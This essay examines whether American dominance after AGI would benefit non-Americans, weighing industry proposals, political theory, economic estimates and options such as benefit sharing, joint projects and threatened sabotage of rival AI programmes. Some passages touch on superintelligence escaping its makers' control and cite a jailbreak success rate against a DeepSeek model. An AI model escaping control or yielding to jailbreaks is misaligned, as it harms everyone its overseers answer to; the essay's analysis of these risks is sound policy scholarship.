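# Would a US-dominated world order after AGI be good for non-Americans?

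## The question and the American case for a democratic lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. Several prominent people in the American AI industry expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, and argue that the United States and its allies must get there ahead of China. They generally add that this would be better for the rest of the world too. Whether they are right matters to the people who live outside the United States, about 96% of the world's population.

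In a US-dominated order after AGI, American companies or the American government would hold the most capable AI systems, and this lead would give the United States economic and military power that no other state could match. Political scientists call a world with one such state unipolar. Hegemony also requires a lasting ability to set the rules that other states live by. Political philosophers use "domination" to mean being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, so a country could be dominated even by an America that left it in peace.

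A person outside the United States has four things to gain or lose. The first is safety from coercion, which includes invasion and sabotage as well as quieter threats, such as a warning that the models running a country's tax office might stop working. The second is access to the technology, including which models people can use, at what price and with whose permission. The third is income, which includes the wages, profits and taxes that stay in a country once machines do much of its work. The fourth is a say in how companies build AI and what governments do with it. A country could gain some of these and lose others. For example, it could buy excellent AI cheaply from California but lose its software firms and have no vote on the rules for AI.

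The answer also depends on the alternative to an American lead. China might lead instead, several powers might hold comparable systems and balance one another, governments might build AGI in a shared project, or AGI might not be built yet. A Taiwanese engineer may find an American lead clearly better than a Chinese one and still prefer a shared project to both. An official in Nairobi who wants cheap models may do best with two rival suppliers. Advocates of an American lead focus mostly on the comparison with China, where their case is strongest.

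### A military lead and the offer that follows it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most military version of the case in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of about 20 to 30 years, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq.

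Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would do the work. A lead of one to three years in AI would then be as decisive as a lead of decades was in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks such a lead could defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

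Aschenbrenner next argues that a dictatorship that reached superintelligence first might last permanently. Past dictators depended on soldiers and policemen who could refuse an order. Robotic forces would not refuse, and AI that assessed every citizen for disloyalty would catch most plots early. He favours an American lead because he trusts political systems that let people discover and correct their mistakes, not because he claims to know the right values.

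A lead would also allow time for safety checks. Aschenbrenner thinks the transition to systems much smarter than their makers will be dangerous, and that a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could pause for six months partway through while researchers checked that they could control what they had built. He dismisses a treaty as fanciful, at least in the early phase, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, each signatory gains too much by cheating.

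Once the United States has clearly won, he would have it offer "China and other adversaries" noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

A Brazilian or an Indonesian would find this offer odd. The guarantee of noninterference goes to rivals, partly because they might otherwise attack in desperation. Countries too weak to threaten anyone appear mainly as places where the United States should use its lead to enforce safety norms. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear bargain, in which countries that accepted controls got help with civilian nuclear technology. This suggests that neutral countries would get something similar from AI, but he does not say so explicitly.

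Third countries would benefit indirectly under his argument, though the benefit could be very large. They would avoid conquest by an AI-armed dictatorship, and there would be a better chance that nobody loses control of the technology. But if, as he assumes, those who have superintelligence hold complete dominance over those who don't, the United States would dominate its friends as well as its enemies. The deal is also hard to reconcile with his fear that AI could make the Chinese government's rule permanent. A promise of noninterference would leave some 1.4 billion Chinese people, who are non-Americans too, under that government.

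### "No third option", and some third options

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies will build a global AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian powers will use AI to entrench themselves and expand. "There is no third option", he wrote (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He wanted a US-led coalition with better security for its AI, many more data centres and power plants, and a common policy on export controls and foreign investment. For global norms, he pointed to bodies like ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names.

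Altman also predicted that authoritarian regimes would keep a close hold on AI's scientific, health and educational benefits (quoted in OODA Loop, 2024). This prediction matters a great deal to poorer countries, but so far it looks wrong about China. Chinese companies have published many of their models as open-weight, meaning that anyone with enough compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) can download and run them. American companies now complain that these models are cheap, good enough and everywhere. Chinese companies may still become less open. Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, reported in May 2026 that they seemed to be keeping their best models private.

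Altman still argues for "democratic AI", but his case for an American lead has become more qualified. In July 2026 his argument still centred on the choice between democracies and authoritarians, according to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026). Yet in Delhi in February 2026 he warned that "centralisation of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin" (Business Report, 2026), and suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) noted that a year earlier he had warned that tight rules could hold America back.

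By September he was telling an interviewer that even a US-Chinese agreement on shared standards and testing would be a wonderful accomplishment, according to Ma (2026) in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*. Such an agreement would be a third option, or at least the start of one.

OpenAI still wants the United States to lead international AI governance. In its June 2026 policy agenda, the company asked policymakers to begin considering international governance bodies and backed a leading American role in setting standards (OpenAI, 2026). *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, has a section headed "The United States should lead". Ruberry (2026) reported that proposal in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* on the eve of the UN General Assembly. In October, Altman said he wanted the United States to lead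 but opposed an arrangement in which only Americans benefit, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of a Politico interview. In a criticism of Anthropic, he also called it unacceptable for a single San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the proceeds.

A non-American might reply that several San Francisco laboratories are not much of an improvement. In April 2026, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* to resist the concentration of power and to see that democratic processes, not only AI companies, decide the important questions. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that he was offering people access to AGI, not a variety of competing providers. The distinction also applies to countries, since access can spread without changing who owns the service or who can withdraw it.

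OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for foreign governments, shows roughly how the bargain works in practice. At the launch, OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries help with data centres on their soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture, and a national start-up fund financed by local and OpenAI money. Partners would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI coordinates the programme with the US government, and said in a companion note on security that working closely with that government was the best way to advance democratic AI.

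The programme has since moved towards schools and training. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, warned that a few countries might gain a lead that others could hardly reverse. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme, so this is partly a sales pitch, but he also gave usage figures. Among the more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others, and income alone does not explain the gap. Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the heaviest users of its agent tools.

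OpenAI's first education partners included Estonia, Greece and Slovakia, along with three countries that are not democracies: the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kazakhstan. OpenAI evidently does not require a country to be a democracy to take part in "democratic AI".

In November 2026 OpenAI added Chile, with support from a US Commerce Department programme for exporting American AI. The Chilean agreement covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that it is non-binding and does not specify any investment. Of the four stakes, these deals help most with access. They may also help with income through the start-up funds, although a partner that invests in Stargate also sends capital to the United States. As for a say in decisions, OpenAI said at the 2025 launch only that it was interested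 in exploring "global democratic input" later.

### A coalition with terms of entry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the bargain with other countries in more detail than Altman or Aschenbrenner. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and the benefits of AI as a carrot, offering those benefits to more and more countries in exchange for support. Eventually, even its rivals would be better off accepting the bargain than competing.

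Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) sets out what membership would involve. He now compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants membership to become steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so.

| Subject | What members would do | Where that leaves a country outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Share them freely with one another | Members deny them to adversaries |
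| Dangerous models | Adopt compatible tests and standards; work together against misuse | It has no stated part in setting the standards |
| Economic benefits | Spread them faster through trade and regulation, for instance by aligning drug approval | Developing countries might receive help |
| Defence | Pool cyberdefence, drones, computing power and intelligence | It gets no protection |
| Repression | Reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt civil-liberties safeguards | It must meet the standard before it can join |
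| Unemployment | Coordinate economic support when AI destroys jobs | It copes alone |

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei hopes that the whole world would eventually join. For a middle power such as Japan or Britain, this is a much better offer than Aschenbrenner's because it specifies that allies would get protection, technology and sovereignty. The ban on repression would also protect people from their own governments. Neither Aschenbrenner's deal nor OpenAI's country programme requires such a ban.

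The position of neutral countries is much less clear. In one sentence Amodei would deny the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition, and in another only to "adversaries". India, Brazil and Indonesia could easily be outside the coalition without being adversaries, so their AI policy would depend on which word he meant. He also doesn't say who would judge whether an applicant meets the standards, or what the other members could do if the United States fell short of them. Formal sovereignty is worth less to countries whose hospitals and armies depend on models made by one other member.

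Anthropic's own forecast suggests that one member would. *2028* (2026), a policy paper it published in May, describes two ways the next two years could go. In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curbs distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's answers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. That would be a big change, since Anthropic put the lead in May 2026 at several months or more, but it cites two estimates as reasons to think the change possible. One is that Huawei's chips would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The other is that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector.

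In this scenario, every company at the frontier is in the United States, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and Chinese firms sell to almost no one except a few autocracies. Anthropic expects the lead to attract partners, who would then strengthen it. It consistently describes this as a lead for "democracies". But French and Korean voters, who also live in democracies, would have no vote over these companies or the government that regulates them.

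Some allies would have another kind of leverage that most countries lack. Anthropic credits the West's advantage in chips partly to firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. A government that can delay shipments of chipmaking machines can use that power in negotiations.

The scenario Anthropic fears is more mixed for non-Americans than Anthropic acknowledges in its paper. In that scenario, Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, Chinese state hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries, and Beijing has the tools for repression on a new scale. Those are serious harms, and people in Taiwan or Xinjiang would feel them first. But Huawei and Alibaba also run data centres across the Global South and sell AI that is slightly worse than American AI and much cheaper. Anthropic counts this as a loss because it gives Beijing influence over those markets.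 It does, but a buyer with two sellers can also play one against the other, and in Anthropic's preferred 2028 most buyers have lost the second seller. Anthropic would gain commercially from that, though this doesn't refute its argument.

### Conduct at home and conduct abroad

All these proposals treat American democracy as a reason for foreigners to trust American power. People outside the United States often ask why a state's conduct at home should predict its conduct abroad. American voters, courts and newspapers restrain the government mainly on behalf of Americans, and a Kenyan harmed by an American decision cannot vote out the government that made it.

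Amodei's proposed safeguards show the gap between the protections for Americans and for foreigners. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing because he thinks nothing could justify using them against Americans, but he accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. He would also stop the bulk purchase and analysis of data that Americans share with private companies. Coalition members would adopt similar rules, so a Belgian would be protected from the Belgian state, but the coalition's terms don't cover what American agencies may do to Belgians.

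Non-Americans still have good grounds to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other, a free press exposes abuses abroad as well as at home, and a government that crushes dissent among its own people faces fewer constraints when it deals with foreigners. This case is weaker for a Vietnamese or an Iranian than for a Belgian, since the record of peace covers democracies' relations with one another. It also assumes that American democracy survives the technology. Amodei himself worries that AI could let a range of actors, including governments and companies, seize power and evade constitutional limits. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it, and places his hope in the wisdom of the American founders, whose constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection.

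Jordan Ryan makes a different complaint in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation. Ryan points out that Amodei's June essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to distribute. Yet they are among the countries most exposed to the dangers Amodei describes, with hospitals that could not cope with an engineered epidemic and weak defences against cyberattack. Ryan also argues that a closed group would fail to achieve its own aims, because it could not inspect places where it has no members, and countries that had no part in writing the rules would have little reason to keep them.

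Ryan prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, a system that governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants a UN process for verifying frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), with the most exposed countries central to setting the standards. An authority broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

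Ryan is right about Amodei's text. In his one sentence on developing countries, Amodei says that coordination "could help" bring them benefits. His 2024 essay had a whole section on growth and poverty in poor countries, but there too he presents them mostly as recipients. The best defence of Amodei is that he expects transformative systems within a year or two, and a coalition of the willing can start before a universal body has agreed on an agenda.

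Ryan concedes that verification is hard. His example is the talks on inspections for biological weapons, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States abandoned a decade of work. The collapse shows that universal schemes are fragile, but also that a broader scheme would need to persuade the United States. Both chief executives have since moved a little towards Ryan's position, at least in public. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Altman and Amodei appealed for global cooperation at the UN in September.

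### A race that nobody wins

The most damaging objection comes from researchers who agree that superintelligence would be as powerful as Aschenbrenner thinks. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, criticized the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024. He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if the first superintelligence escapes its makers' control, everyone loses, no matter who built it. Tegmark therefore calls the competition to build it a suicide race. He wants each government, out of self-interest, to ban uncontrollable systems on its own territory and pursue AI tools that people can control.

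*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman also argue that both sides will cut corners on safety, and that whoever wins will hold enough power to endanger democracy at home.

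They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each side prefers restraint as long as it is confident that the other is restraining itself too. The practical task is therefore to build that confidence through verification. Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties depends on cheating being worth the risk, and it would not be if cheating produced a machine nobody could control.

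The American side replies that a lead makes caution possible. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models early and makes governments reluctant to regulate, and that a large American advantage would make Beijing more willing to talk about safety. Its paper also gives two reasons to worry about a Chinese win. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. This evidence is more about misuse than loss of control, but it suggests that who leads does matter for safety, though Tegmark's picture can seem to imply otherwise.

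But a lead protects people only if it is real and the leader uses some of it for caution. Situational Awareness describes American laboratories so leaky that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models and wipe out the lead. It also predicts tremendous incentives for a first strike during the race. A country outside the race would share those dangers in full and have no way to slow it down. The American proposal that comes closest to offering one is Amodei's plan for compulsory testing, under which a government could block a model that poses unacceptable risks, but the US government would hold that power over the models that matter most.

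## What theory and economic models predict for other countries

Robert Kagan (1998) argued in *The Benevolent Empire* that American hegemony was good for a vast portion of the world's people and better than any realistic alternative. Kagan, a historian of American foreign policy, thought Americans had come to believe after 1945 that their own safety and prosperity depended on that of other countries, and that this belief, rather than selflessness, made them behave almost generously. They helped rebuild Europe and Asia into commercial rivals, and they risked nuclear attack on their own cities to deter attacks on their allies.

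Kagan also asked the critics which country they would prefer in charge. He doubted that France, China or Russia would use such power better, and he noted that Europeans who called for a multipolar world were cutting their defence budgets. That challenge is still fair, but his best examples of generosity come from the Cold War, when the United States needed allies against the Soviet Union. Kagan himself wrote that the Soviet threat had disciplined Americans and that this discipline was gone by 1998.

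He now thinks the order he praised is gone too. In an interview that Michigan Public (2026) carried in February, the host quoted him as saying that President Trump had destroyed it in a single year. By March, in an essay that Goddard (2026) excerpted in *America Is Now a Rogue Superpower*, he was describing the United States as weaker and more isolated than at any time since the 1930s. This suggests that the benevolence depended heavily on who governed in Washington, though it doesn't refute what he wrote about the Cold War.

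### Why a leader might tie its own hands

John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that a dominant state can have self-interested reasons to restrain itself. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) studies the settlements that follow major wars, when the winner suddenly has far more power than anyone else. The winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build institutions that bind everyone, including itself. A leader that binds itself gives up some freedom of action, but weaker states then cooperate without constant threats, and the leader may continue to benefit from the rules after its power has declined. Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, under which the loser of an election doesn't lose everything.

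The United States bound itself more tightly in Europe than in East Asia. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, pointed out that it accepted NATO's constraints because it wanted a great deal from Europe, including a Germany tied to its neighbours. It wanted less from East Asia, so it made separate deals with each country there and kept more freedom for itself. He added that the argument weakens if American officials think unipolarity will last forever, because only then would they have an incentive to reduce their commitments to shared rules.

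AGI could produce both conditions at once. If machines can do the work of soldiers, engineers and factory hands, the United States needs fewer allied troops and foreign workers, and if most of the world's output is American, foreign customers matter less. The American lead might also look permanent if AI keeps extending it. The United States could still want foreign minerals and chipmaking machines, help in finding hidden data centres, and a promise that nobody will attack American ones. These needs would give other countries some bargaining power, but few countries can meet many of them.

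Ikenberry gives some grounds for hope. He argues that a very large power gap makes binding easier, because the leader can do without short-term gains and the weak are eager for protection. He also thinks Americans are deeply attached to the rule of law. But Randall Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book while doubting how much "binding institutions" explain. Robert Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, observes that the hegemon always remained free to break the law when it wished, since nobody outside could stop it.

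The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to a hegemon that never used that discretion, because he thinks having it is enough for domination. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) gives the example of a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well from one another. They are still unfree because they depend on its goodwill. Pettit argues that a stronger state or a multinational corporation can also dominate a whole country, with economic penalties and threats as well as armies. This matters to him because the country's citizens then no longer fully control the laws they live under.

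He proposes a "straight-talk test", which a country's representatives pass if they can speak frankly to others without having to talk like supplicants. A finance minister who drops a planned tax on American technology firms because her country's hospitals run on an American AI model would fail the test, even if nobody in Washington had said anything to her.

A poor country might still reasonably accept some domination in return for cheap medicine and electricity, and Pettit's argument doesn't show that it would be wrong to. In a world with several great powers, those powers could still dominate weaker countries, as China has dominated Vietnam. Pettit's practical point is harder to dismiss. A US lead in superintelligence might last for generations, and foreigners would have to trust every president elected in that time.

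### Richer, but with less power

A country could gain income and lose power at the same time. Suppose the United States starts with 26% of world output and grows 30% a year for ten years, a rate that Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could bring, while the rest of the world grows 3% a year. If world output starts at 100, American output rises from 26 to about 358, and the rest of the world's rises from 74 to about 99. The rest of the world is 34% richer, but its share of world output has fallen from 74% to about 22%.

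The 34% could give families outside the United States better food, housing and medical care. For national defence, though, a country's share of world output matters more. If every country spends 3% of its output on defence, the rest of the world's combined budget starts at almost three times the American one and ends at less than a third of it. That comparison ignores differences in weapon quality, which would probably also favour the United States.

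These growth rates illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Change in the rest's income | The rest's share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | +34% | 22% |
| The boom stops after five years | +16% | 47% |
| The United States grows 10% a year | +34% | 60% |
| AI spreads, and the rest grows 15% a year | +305% | 46% |
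| The boom hurts the rest, which shrinks 1% a year | −10% | 16% |
| The rest acquires a claim on a tenth of American output | +83% | 30% |

The fourth row supports sharing access. Other countries become four times as rich, and although their share of the world economy falls, they keep nearly half of it. The last row treats income separately from output. A tenth of American output in the tenth year would be worth more than all the other countries' own growth, so foreigners who owned American assets could do well even if the boom happened entirely in the US.

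The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of 3% growth elsewhere. This assumes that American machines don't put foreign exporters out of business or drive up the price of energy that other countries import. The 3% is also an average, so a country that exports copper might grow much faster, and one that relies on call centres much more slowly.

### What economists have estimated

Most published estimates are for ordinary AI adoption and are far smaller than those for AGI. One of the most detailed sets comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses three factors to estimate each country's productivity gains, then feeds those gains into a model of the world economy. The first factor is exposure, the extent to which AI can affect a country's jobs. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly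 exposed, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The second is preparedness, which covers skills, institutions and digital infrastructure. The third is access to chips, data and services.

In one model, AI raises world output over ten years by nearly 4% in the high scenario and 1.3% in the low one. The United States gains most, at 5.6% and 1.9%, and advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. China's gain is near the middle, because it is well prepared for AI but relies more on manufacturing, where AI has less effect. In a scenario with limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but does not close it.

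The access result is the most relevant one for a US-dominated order, since Washington can restrict access far more easily than it can change another country's schools. The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American AI made such a restriction less hypothetical. But the IMF model leaves out unemployment and the distribution of income within countries, which full automation would probably change most. In the model's high scenario, AI raises American output by 5.6% after a decade, while in the worked example output reaches almost 14 times its starting level.

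Other studies of current AI also suggest that richer countries will gain more. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, covered 56 economies and 16 industries. It combined each industry's reliance on knowledge work with each country's readiness for AI, and found larger short-run gains in advanced economies. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) argues that poorer countries may gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services, weaker infrastructure and less access to finance.

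*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) draws on records of how people in many countries used Anthropic's models between January 2025 and February 2026 to build an index of how concentrated AI's value is among occupations. The index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in rich countries but is close to 1 in developing economies, meaning that a small group of professionals there generates nearly all the value. A developing country can therefore have enthusiastic AI users and still see little effect on most people's work.

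*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), concentrates on Asia and the Pacific. It suggests that AI could add around two percentage points to the region's annual growth, much more than the IMF's figures imply. But the UNDP is as worried as the IMF about the gap between rich and poor countries. It warns that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up, because countries start with such different levels of skills, electricity and computing power.

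Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 2021 how such a reversal could happen. Many countries have escaped poverty by using cheap labour to attract factories and then learning from them. Automation could close that route, a warning that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) repeats when discussing AGI's effect on development. If robots in Ohio can sew shirts for less than workers in Dhaka, Bangladesh must cut its shirt prices while paying the same for imports, so it gets poorer even as world output rises. Korinek and Stiglitz reason from theory and do not forecast a number, but they show why the figure could be lower than the 3% in the worked example.

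Few economists have modelled full automation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) does, comparing it with AI as a tool and AI that automates only some essential tasks. The paper predicts that, without redistribution, the gains would go mainly to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI companies and data centres. It covers distribution between people, not countries, but most of those companies are American.

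*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) imagines several futures for the Global South. In the best one, AGI brings expertise to everyone and location stops mattering. In the worst, rich regions no longer need poorer countries' labour or even their resources, and bypass these countries instead of exploiting them. It is plausible that rich regions would stop needing the labour, but less plausible that they would stop needing the resources, since data centres and robots require copper, lithium and land. How good a price Chile or Congo could charge for these resources would depend partly on whether they could safely refuse to sell.

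### Bargaining while the leverage lasts

Other countries could respond by bargaining before they lose the means to. The fullest plan for this comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at the British institute Forethought. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026), he focuses on countries like Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI speeds up AI research so much that its capabilities leap ahead. Davidson thinks the United States could, by default, end up producing something like 99% of world output. That would take about 24 years at the growth rates in the worked example, so he is evidently imagining something faster.

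In the first stage of the plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military power as they can. They host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, buy shares in AI companies, and support American foreign policy so that Washington wants them to be strong. As a last resort, they threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Much later, they might demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access.

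Davidson hopes that access alone might be enough. AI companies may capture only a small part of the value their models create, with the rest going to the owners of things that AI needs, such as factories, brands and expert knowledge. Most of those are outside the United States. His argument seems right for factories, but AGI would replace much of the expert knowledge on his list, and good robots would replace physical labour.

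Other writers recommend less confrontational forms of leverage. Anton Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, advises countries to build a strong position in a bottleneck, a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This would raise incomes and make a cut-off more harmful to both sides, though the lost revenue would affect an American company much sooner than an American president.

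The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the plan. Taiwan, which makes the most important chips, is in the worst position to make it because it relies on the United States for protection from China. Japan and South Korea are in only a slightly better position. The Netherlands might succeed once if it bluffed alone.

In the second, more original stage, middle powers would demand that any American superintelligence refuse to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, and in exchange its allies would keep trading with it and would not threaten its data centres. If the promise held, it would come close to what Pettit wants, because it would remove America's power to interfere as well as its intention to.

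Davidson acknowledges that a promise would not bind Americans if they could cancel it by retraining the AI, switching it off or building another. To make the promise irrevocable, they would have to give lasting military and political power to a machine, which many of them would consider insane. Foreign inspectors would also have to check much more than the training process, a task he compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

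As a compromise, he proposes a two-year commitment, long enough to get through the sudden jump in software and into a period when the United States needs physical supplies from its allies. The worked example partly supports this, because in it other countries still produce 64% of world output after two years. But military technology might change faster than output. A commenter on the post also made the more basic objection that most of the risk lies in failing to align superintelligence at all, so adding to that risk for a fairer division would be pointless. The plan also offers very little to Kenya or Bolivia, which have neither chip factories nor nuclear weapons.

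### Sharing the money

Benefit sharing could reach those countries. The best-known version is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a large part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. Companies might sign because the promise costs almost nothing today and earns goodwill. They would find it much harder to keep the promise once they had made the profits, and a US government that wanted the money could tax it first or forbid the transfer.

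*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. The paper separates a "Compute North", whose governments have authority over AI chips, from a "Compute South", which has to rent them. Under a tax on usage, Ghana could collect revenue without relying on donations when Ghanaians use an American model, even if the company and its chips are in Texas. Ghana would still need the supplier to stay and the US government not to retaliate, and a small market has little bargaining power if the supplier threatens to leave or the US threatens retaliation.

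Shares in AI companies are a third possibility, and the worked example suggests they could be very valuable. Contracts and shares are also harder to ignore than charitable promises, because American investors rely on the same laws. But the United States can freeze foreigners' assets, as it has often done to governments it opposes, so ownership would protect income only while relations stayed good.

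All of these schemes deal with money and don't change who controls the AI systems. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues for also sharing some power over the most capable systems. It would be harder to persuade the leading country to accept this, but a country with some control over the systems that generate the money could more easily insist on being paid.

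### A shared project

A multilateral AGI project would give other countries that control. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested in 2025 that it could copy Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' investment determined their votes. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes, but under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40%. The United States quickly got a global system under its leadership, while its partners got service, part-ownership and a growing say in how the system was run.

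Intelsat is a useful precedent because the United States led in satellites and still agreed to share. But it had a reason to share that it may not have with AGI. International calls had to pass through ground stations abroad, which foreign governments controlled, so without them a satellite network would have had almost no one to connect. American AI, by contrast, can make a lot of money in the domestic market.

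The United States might still join a joint AGI project to pool scarce chips, keep its allies away from China, and reduce the chance that anyone attacks its data centres. Keeping it in the project would be harder, because if the chips and the trained model were all in the United States, it could take them. Members could spread the data centres over several countries and require several governments' keys to run the model, but this would slow the work and give thieves more places to steal the model from. If votes were weighted, the poorest countries would have almost no say unless the founders reserved some votes for them.

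Governments could instead share the power to stop AGI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

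The United States and China have a clear reason to sign if they believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and mutual inspection gives each a way to catch the other cheating. The plan offers other countries a lot of safety but little say in how the agreement is governed. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and other states with significant power or leverage could join it later. Countries that joined the agreement could get security and access to permitted AI, while those that refused could face sanctions. An Indian government might resent this arrangement but still prefer it to an American superintelligence.

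### Threatening sabotage

The last device doesn't need the leader's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Wang led Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try to gain a monopoly.

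"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments make the threat of sabotaging rival AI projects more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. The United States would cooperate because it couldn't reliably protect its own facilities, and would continue for as long as that remained true.

Rivals could have only a short time in which sabotage can stop the leader. AI progress is harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion because it is gradual, and nobody has defined the point at which an ordinary training run becomes a bid for monopoly. Spies may miss a software breakthrough, and bombs can't destroy one that the leader has copied to many sites. Better AI could also strengthen the leader's cyberdefences until sabotage stopped working. The danger of an attack is greatest just before then, because a rival that waited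 would lose the chance.

Only a few countries could credibly make such a threat. The rest would depend on China, or perhaps Russia, for protection from an American monopoly, and either would act for its own reasons. An Indonesian might gain some freedom from the stand-off, as non-aligned countries sometimes did in the Cold War, but would get no income from it and no say in when to attack. Indonesian banks and hospitals would also go down if they ran on a data centre that China disabled.

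## How the United States has used its leads in nuclear weapons, chips and AI models

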